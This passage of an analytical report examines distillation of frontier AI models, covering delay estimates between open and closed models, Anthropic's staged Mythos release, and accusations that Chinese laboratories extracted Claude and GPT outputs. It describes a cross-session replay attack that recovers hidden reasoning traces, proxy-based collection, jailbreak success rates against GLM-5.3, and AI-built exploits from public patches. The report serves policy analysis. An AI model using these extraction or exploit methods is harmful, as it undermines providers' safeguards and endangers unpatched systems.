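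His technical reason is that reinforcement learning has to score the student model's own attempts. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute, and a laboratory can't buy them from a rival's API. Beren (2026), who works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models, makes the same point in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. Beren says that companies mostly use distilled data to get training started, while the major gains in ability come from reinforcement learning.

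Published training recipes are consistent with this. According to Raschka, most of the computing power in Inkling's post-training went into reinforcement learning, which involved more than 30 million attempts. Interconnects lists three separate reinforcement-learning stages for GLM-5, another Chinese model. Beren writes that China has plenty of experts who could write training data by hand, and that laboratories distil because it is much cheaper.

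The share of computing power that a training step uses is a poor measure of how much the result depends on that step. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes that happen. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 tries. If it makes 100 attempts, there is about a 1 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, so training usually has nothing to reinforce. If a few thousand purchased solutions first raise its success rate to one in 50, the chance rises to about 87 per cent. The purchased data might be a tiny fraction of the total cost and still determine whether the expensive stage works. How often this happens in practice is an empirical question, and a laboratory with enough time and money could get past the same obstacle with easier problems or solutions written by people.

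Lambert's own account supports this reply. He writes that distilling from the leading model in an area can give "massive performance boosts", particularly to a laboratory without a full training pipeline in that area. The builders who do the least work themselves may therefore gain the most from each answer they buy. Sequoia credits Chinese laboratories with strong research of their own, but it also describes distillation as shrinking the costly final gap between a good base model and one near the frontier. If a danger threshold lies within that gap, distillation could contribute a small part of a model's total ability and still take it past the threshold.

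In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Kevin Xu expects that losing access to American models would set some laboratories back only temporarily. If so, leakage helps a rival gain an ability sooner but has little effect on whether it gains it. A safety case could account for this by estimating the delay, but that would still mean counting the leakage.

### The accusers' interests and their own training data

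Critics also distrust the companies making the accusations. American laboratories lose money when cheap models imitate theirs, and they want governments to act. Variant predicts that the laboratories will lobby, on national security grounds, to stop American companies from using Chinese models, which would remove competitors they can't stop through copyright or contract law. Beijing rejects the accusations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has threatened countermeasures if Washington uses the accusations to hold back Chinese AI.

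The accusers also trained their models on other people's work without asking. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports the accusations alongside copyright lawsuits against the US companies. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of more than seven million pirated books, and OpenAI faces a dozen copyright cases in New York. In 2023 Anthropic told the US Copyright Office that training on copyrighted works is lawful because it analyses them for a different purpose and doesn't stop anyone selling the originals. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their own conduct differed from DeepSeek's and received no answer before publication.

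Henderson and Lemley call the resulting position an "uncomfortable asymmetry", in which companies use the world's data freely and then forbid others to learn from their models. When Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping its site against its user agreement, Anthropic argued that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims, according to Variant. A distiller would make the same argument against Anthropic's terms. In March 2026 a federal judge rejected Anthropic's argument, though only in deciding which court should hear the case. The judge's reasoning could eventually help Anthropic defend the terms it imposes on its own customers.

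The companies have some answers to the charge of hypocrisy. The court in the books case ruled that training itself was fair use, and the settlement covered the piracy. A student model can also replace its teacher commercially, while a chatbot rarely replaces a particular novel, and another court rejected the fair use defense of a start-up that copied a legal publisher's material to train a competing research tool. Inkling is a weak example of hypocrisy, since Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5's weights and, as Sequoia points out, Thinking Machines had a legal way to learn from it. xAI's admitted use of OpenAI's technology is a better example.

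None of this settles whether leakage is dangerous. A company's record may be a good reason to deny it sympathy or damages, but the people a dangerous student model might hurt have no part in the dispute over books or market share. The critics also have interests at stake. Lambert and Beren have both built models with distilled data, and Variant says openly that the law on distillation affects its investments.

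The accusers' interests are a good reason to check their figures independently and to be suspicious of their policy proposals. Those interests also make it awkward for a provider to leave leakage out of its own safety case. In his February essay in Interconnects, Lambert pointed out that a company that really considered distillation an extreme risk could offer its best models only in its own products and not through an API. He expected no leading laboratory to do so. A provider that tells legislators distillation threatens national security, but keeps selling the model's outputs, has accepted that its deployment contributes to the threat, so its safety case can hardly treat the same effect as somebody else's concern.

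## The case for claiming a delay instead of a barrier

If Kevin Xu is right that rivals cut off from American models would catch up anyway, a closed deployment can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. A developer could still usefully argue that private weights, filters and access rules will keep the ability out of most hands for some months, and that this gives others enough time to prepare. Capability leakage then matters because it shortens the delay.

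### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can strengthen their defences. She was answering a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models.

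Toner objects that although training the best model in the world gets more expensive over time, matching any given level of performance soon gets much cheaper. Helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of performance, so the number of people who can build a model that does it keeps growing. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Distillation is one reason catching up gets cheaper. Nuclear controls had an easier target because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that this made the controls partly enforceable, but that they still required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

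Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can start it earlier by forecasting dangerous abilities, for instance with trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. They can also end it later by temporarily keeping new models private. She thought the buffer for novices making known pathogens had already begun in 2025, because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving meaningful help. Her suggestions for using the time include helping infrastructure operators rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She describes the list as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

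*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) anticipated this idea. It argued that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and urged societies to also work on reducing the harm they should expect from a given ability once it has spread to a given extent.

### How far open models trail closed ones

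The best available measure of the buffer is the lag between closed-weight models and the open-weight models that later match them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated this lag in May 2026 using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

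The test for catching up was generous. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the simulations Epoch used to represent uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

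*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and DeepSeek V4-Pro, giving each five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older. AISI also ran the models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model almost seven months older.

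AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for models from 2025. Seven months may be too low for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated attack than a seven-month-old closed model that wasn't at the frontier. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

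Newer estimates are at the long end of that range. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, published in September.

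The lag also depends on which part of a skill the test measures. Z.ai's figures show GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, by 84.5 to 83.8 per cent, but well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, by 54.4 to 78.0 per cent. Baptista and Chen reported the figures for Reuters in August, and nobody had independently verified them. A developer that claimed a delay on "cyber capabilities" in general could therefore already be wrong about finding flaws, even if the claim held for attacks.

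### What distillation takes off the delay

These lags don't show how much distillation matters, because open-weight developers also catch up through their own research, better chips and published methods. Leakage's marginal contribution is the part of the catching up that would not have happened so soon without it:

marginal contribution = T_without − T_actual

T_actual is the date on which people outside the provider's controls get a specified ability, and T_without is the date on which they would have got it if nobody had trained on the provider's outputs.

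Suppose a company announces a closed model on 1 January that can break into hospital systems, and anyone can download an equally capable model on 1 July. The measured lag is six months. If the second model would have arrived on 1 October without distillation, then distillation's marginal contribution is three months, because hospitals would otherwise have had nine months to prepare. If it would have arrived on 15 July, the marginal contribution is only two weeks, though the measured lag is the same.

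How much harm the lost time does depends on how long the hospitals need. If they need D months to prepare, the extra time they spend exposed because of leakage in the first case is

max(0, D − 6) − max(0, D − 9)

Leakage doesn't harm hospitals that need four months to prepare, because they finish before the model arrives either way. Those that need eight months are exposed for two months instead of none, and those that need a year are exposed for three extra months. Hospitals that never prepare are attacked three months sooner, and the remaining delay only postpones the attacks.

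Nobody has observed T_without, because the outputs of closed models were on sale the whole time their rivals were training. Knowing what a rival trained on wouldn't be enough to work out the date either. Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model on answers from Claude Fable 5, but proof of that would not show how good Kimi K3 would have been without them, or what Moonshot would have done with the money and time it saved. A laboratory could train the same model twice, with and without purchased answers, but at the frontier both runs would be very expensive. Even then, the version without the answers might be a poor guide to what the laboratory would have built if it had planned from the start to do without them.

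A rougher estimate converts a gain in score into time. If training on a closed model's answers raised an open model's score by six points, and open models were otherwise gaining two points a month, the answers would have saved about three months. These numbers are also invented. The calculation assumes that the gain lasts through the rest of training, which is doubtful if reinforcement learning would have produced most of it anyway.

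Changes in the lag can't settle the question. The cyber lag measured by AISI shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while the general lag measured by Epoch grew slightly, and either could have happened with or without more distillation.

### The staged release of Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic tried to use a period like this when it released its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at hacking. According to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026), it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. It gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, and that the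 company expected this ability to spread and wanted to give defenders a head start. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Anthropic then put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with extra safeguards and kept Mythos 5 for approved users. In June, it suspended Fable 5 worldwide after the US government blocked foreign access, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*.

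The first stage limited distillation as well as misuse, because only the chosen organisations could collect the model's answers. Once Fable was on sale, anyone could buy its harmless answers. If training on those answers can transfer dangerous abilities, the public release may have started to shorten the delay even if no safeguard failed.

Anthropic says the head start lasted less than five months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic compared the two models on flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in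 56. The difference is small enough to be chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, however, and Barry's wider index shows a longer lag of six to seven months. Counted back from August, that puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 is also a reason to doubt that distillation determines how long the delay is. Z.ai couldn't simply buy Mythos Preview's answers, since Anthropic never sold the model to the public, and Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 may still have learned from other closed models, and Fable 5 was on sale for part of the summer. But if GLM-5.3 gained this ability mostly through practice, T_without was close to T_actual for it, and even perfect protection of Anthropic's outputs would have added little delay.

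### Whether a delay is worth claiming

A delay protects people only if developers use it to find flaws, write fixes, ship them, and get users to install them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tests whether AI can exploit a flaw after its fix is public but before users receive it. Mozilla publishes security fixes in the Firefox browser's code before the update reaches users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public at the time, and it turned those fixes into working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Similar attempts on Chrome failed, though the researchers don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

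This makes the 10,000 vulnerabilities harder to count as a success. Each fix makes users safer once they install it, but publishing it also shows attackers where to look in software that hasn't been updated. The remedy is to shorten the time between a fix's release and its installation. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues warn that this may still be too slow, because their attacks took less than two days to build. Many organisations that depend on critical software can't update nearly that quickly. A hospital may have to test an update against its medical equipment before installing it, whereas an attacker can switch to a better model as soon as it is available.

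The developer also doesn't control when the period ends, which depends on the most capable model that anyone else releases without effective safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's two-week hold was temporary, while OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated attempts. A claim about a delay is therefore partly a forecast of what competitors will do, and past lags are an uncertain guide. A developer that had relied on AISI's 2025 range of six to ten months would have expected Mythos Preview's head start to last until at least October, but by Anthropic's reckoning it ended in August.

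The delay may shorten with later releases, because better teacher models give distillers better answers and developers of open models can reuse what they learned from the last round. The evidence for a steady decline is mixed, however, since AISI's figures fell but Epoch's latest cyber reading is back at six to seven months. Even a constant delay could protect people less if AI improves faster, because more new dangers would appear during each one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new dangerous ability appears every four months and each takes a year to prepare for. Defenders would always be working on three at once, and an open model would match each ability long before they had finished. Toner allows for this, writing that if several new threats arrive together within a few years, "I don't particularly like our chances".

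The ability also tends to get cheaper once it spreads. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 in computing with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. An attacker who couldn't afford many attempts with the closed model may be able to afford them with its open successor, so the end of the delay can remove the safeguards and also bring in more attackers.

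A delay is also more useful against some dangers than others. Software companies can fix a flaw in days, but building the capacity to produce vaccines quickly takes years. Neither AISI's nor Barry's figures include an expected lag for biological weapons, so a developer that wants to claim a delay there needs a separate estimate. Toner entirely excludes the risk that people lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of adapting to such a loss of control.

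## What providers and governments say has been taken

Distillation can shorten the delay only if rivals collect enough answers to learn from. Nearly all the public figures on how much they have collected come from the companies that sell the answers and from the US government. Both have made larger and more specific claims since early 2025.

### From DeepSeek R1 to the February 2026 disclosures

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning, and the company's app became the most popular free app on the iPhone. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI soon said it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling OpenAI's models. OpenAI investigated DeepSeek and others but published no logs or examples.

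DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when Nature published its paper on R1 along with the reviewers' questions. DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which contain answers that OpenAI's models wrote. Reviewers normally see a description of the training data and not the data itself, so the exchange couldn't settle whether the denial was true.

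Three American companies, including OpenAI and Google, made new accusations in February 2026. OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees "developed code to access U.S. AI models" and obtain their outputs, Just Security reports. According to Lawfare, Google disclosed an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, but it did not name the company behind the attack.

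Only Anthropic gave counts for each company. It reported over 16 million exchanges (a request and the reply to it) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which yields reasoning data even when the provider hides the model's actual reasoning. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

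The White House made similar accusations on 23 April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models. Kratsios also conceded that the copies don't match the originals' full abilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), though they let foreign companies sell similar models for less. By July Anthropic had also accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts in six weeks.

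### The two reports of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued joint advisory AA26-251A on distillation by Chinese AI companies. It gives advice to providers and accuses six companies of taking "billions of tokens" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, through millions of requests, since at least late 2024. The six are Z.ai, StepFun, MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and argue that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

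The agencies say that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3, and that DeepSeek used American models to train R1 and its general-purpose model V3. Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies also judge that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this is not an accusation that Beijing directed them.

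Anthropic published its own figures two days later. Press accounts attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the same number and calls the campaign the largest distillation attack the company has measured. Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five. The daily averages below assume each campaign ran throughout its period.

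| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

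DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July is about 80 times what Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Nathan Lambert had only the earlier figure when he judged in February that DeepSeek's use of Claude was too small to matter much.

Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed prompt to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, then turned the results into supervised fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Moonshot and DeepSeek used a more roundabout method. Claude's API hides the reasoning trace and sends the customer an encrypted reference to it, which the customer returns with the next request so that the model can continue from where it stopped. Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into readable text. Anthropic calls this a cross-session replay attack.

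Both companies also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them. In one ten-day period Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests from people who believed they were using Kimi. It showed them Claude's replies and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

Anthropic gave no counts for the remaining two laboratories. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax, according to Anthropic, used a shell company to run a proxy service that resells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect users' exchanges with them. Such transcripts are hard for Anthropic to count because the requests come from many unrelated users and the laboratory may never query Claude itself.

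### New claims after September

On 30 September OpenAI described a campaign against its models in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It began in early July and targeted the reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that on 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users that matched an extraction pattern, and that the attempts were "not necessarily successful". OpenAI then traced similar prompts to more than 15,000 users and shut the campaign down by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core group of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but couldn't tell whether everyone involved belonged to one operation.

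On 12 October Anthropic announced that, according to its own early evidence, new defences had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's more exact claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The reduction therefore applies to reasoning traces on one company's platform, and distillers may still collect final answers there or buy reasoning elsewhere.

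Later that month The Information, a technology news site, reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds that, according to the sources, Anthropic's tighter defences had pushed the two companies towards OpenAI. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not confirmed the claim at the time, and nobody has published technical records that would support it.

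### How the accused have answered

Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies in the September advisory answered requests for comment. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI, according to Bloomberg, as cited by The Next Web.

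Chinese officials took a milder line in private. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report of 17 November, describes a July meeting in Chengdu at which American officials complained about the collection of model outputs. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. In the same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies that committed such theft. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

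People who accept that distillation is widespread still disagree about how much it has helped Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered a measurement, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the September disclosures don't include a measurement for China's AI industry as a whole.

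### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can confirm that Chinese researchers train models on the outputs of American ones, because some of those researchers have published papers about it. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and using the 10,750 examples that resulted to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had trained smaller Qwen models on material from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These papers describe open and fairly small projects, so they don't confirm the accusations about fake accounts or millions of exchanges.

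For the larger campaigns, the public has to trust the providers. In February Anthropic said it based its attributions on IP address matches, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. It said it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against its published product plans. Some of this could be strong evidence, particularly if the metadata contained employees' names. But outsiders can check only the profiles and the product plans, which prove nothing without Anthropic's logs.

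Proxy services make attribution harder. Laboratories in China usually reach Claude through resellers that run thousands of accounts for many customers. Anthropic found that some accounts serving Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and it had already reported in February that one proxy network mixed distillation with unrelated traffic. The 151 million figure would include other companies' requests if Anthropic assigned whole accounts to Alibaba, but it could be sound if Anthropic assigned each request separately. The earlier count for Alibaba, which covered 25,000 accounts, is also hard to compare with the September report, which describes a main pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second pool of unstated size.

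There is better evidence for the replay method. Anthropic and OpenAI each described operators carrying encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another, and each linked the practice to Moonshot. Independent researchers showed that the method worked. According to Tom's Hardware, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, dated 10 August, describes feeding a frontier model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same provider, which wrote it out in plain text. The test succeeded on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, and failed after the companies had acknowledged the researchers' report. Anyone who found the method could therefore have extracted hidden reasoning, whether or not Moonshot was responsible for all the activity attributed to it.

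The list of distilled models in the agencies' advisory can't be right as written. It names twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until 7 August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 that same week and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September. At least eight of the twelve came out after R1, which the agencies date to early 2025.

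DeepSeek updated both models after launch, so the agencies may have meant the later versions and written "mid-2025" instead of late 2025. That would explain V3, which DeepSeek was still updating in the second half of the year, but not R1, whose last update came in May. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to the original R1, which fits OpenAI's first accusation. The agencies don't appear to have corrected the list.

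Moonshot's list also includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, so training on its answers takes nothing OpenAI was trying to protect. Mistakes like these suggest the agencies compiled the lists without checking each entry against the dates and licences, but they don't show that the main accusation is false.

The claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5 matters most for safety, because an open-weight rival would have learned from one of the most capable models on public sale. Moonshot would have had little time to do this. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and suspended it for a time that month, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3 by July. A few weeks could still be enough to collect data for the last stages of training, since Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

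Anthropic's report doesn't confirm the claim. It states that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and the case where it describes Fable is Zhipu's, in which safeguards frustrated an attempt to extract cyber skills. Its account of Moonshot mentions Opus, which received the vast majority of the relayed requests. The agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks, or Moonshot may have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller. No one has published evidence of either, so the claim rests on the agencies' word.

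### What the exchanges amount to in tokens and money

An exchange can be a single line or a long program, so the counts alone don't show how much text the laboratories obtained. Suppose that each exchange contains between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, and that the buyer pays $25 per million tokens, which was Anthropic's list price for the output of Claude Opus 4.6. The cost is then

cost = exchanges × tokens per exchange × price per token

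For Alibaba the lower figure is 151 million × 2,000 × $0.000025, or about $7.6 million.

| Laboratory | Tokens | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 300 billion to 1.5 trillion | $7.6 million to $38 million |
| Moonshot | 46 billion to 230 billion | $1.2 million to $5.8 million |
| DeepSeek | 24 billion to 121 billion | $600,000 to $3 million |
| Zhipu | 7 billion to 34 billion | $170,000 to $850,000 |
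| Xiaomi | 0.8 billion to 4 billion | $20,000 to $100,000 |

Together the five total 380 billion to 1.9 trillion tokens, worth $9.5 million to $47.5 million. As a rough check, Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. That is closer to the top of the range than the bottom, though the refused traffic may cover a longer period and more companies.

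The laboratories probably paid less than these sums. Anthropic charged only $5 per million input tokens, so the cost would be 40 per cent lower if half the tokens were the customer's own text. The agencies describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers to save money, and Anthropic describes proxy services that use stolen cards and API keys.

The amount of useful training data is harder to estimate. An agent that needs 50 calls to Claude to fix a program produces 50 exchanges but only one finished example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges during its busiest ten days to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Moonshot's total may include many relayed customer requests that never reached a training set. But the counts leave out purchased transcripts, exchanges with other providers' models and anything Anthropic failed to detect.

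At the same price of $25 per million, 10 billion tokens for R1 and V3 would have cost DeepSeek about $250,000. That is less than 5 per cent of the $5.6 million training cost that the agencies call misleading, which casts doubt on their argument. DeepSeek had also presented that figure as the cost of a single training run, excluding earlier research. The agencies' argument would be stronger if they meant the cost of producing the data another way, such as by paying experts to write it. Their phrase "billions of tokens" is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's count, since Alibaba's exchanges alone would total hundreds of billions even at 2,000 tokens each. They may have used the phrase loosely, or counted only the tokens they could attribute themselves.

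Given these numbers, a developer writing a safety case can't assume that a distiller is small. A premise that covers 10,000 requests would have to cover about 15,000 times as many to include Alibaba. Even the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues set as the limit for a novice pays for between 120,000 and 600,000 exchanges at $25 per million tokens, a range that includes the 150,000 Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek. The 10,750 examples in the Shanghai Jiao Tong project would cost less than $3,000 on the same assumptions, though the team also needed an open-weight model to start from, computing power to train it, and people who knew how to do so.

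## How far a student model gets from a teacher's outputs

Researchers can measure how much a student model gains from a teacher's outputs by testing it before and after training on them. This measures the gain directly, unlike a count of purchased answers. In 2023, such experiments suggested that imitation was a poor shortcut. Since 2025, with better base models and teachers that write out their reasoning, the gains have been much larger.

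### Imitation before reasoning traces

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

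But on benchmarks of factual questions, programming and general knowledge, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse, however much imitation data the researchers added. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and crowd workers without expert knowledge missed their errors.

Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model only on about 6,000 questions and answers resembling one factual benchmark, its accuracy on that benchmark quickly approached ChatGPT's. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. They concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would require either an unwieldy amount of data or a better base model. By 2025 developers could download much better base models.

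### What reasoning traces changed

DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning and then used it as a teacher. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen models on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1, and these students outperformed the small models that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a student's gains on AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American competition for strong secondary-school students), MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 doctoral-level science questions). The rough starting point is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the ordinary assistant model of the same size and family.

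| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 32B student of R1 | R1 | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 86% |
| MATH500 | 84.0 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 58% |

The student closed most of the gap in mathematics but less of it in science, which also requires factual knowledge. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the student also outscored OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and coding. Its lead on AIME was less than one problem, according to the figures in *s1*.

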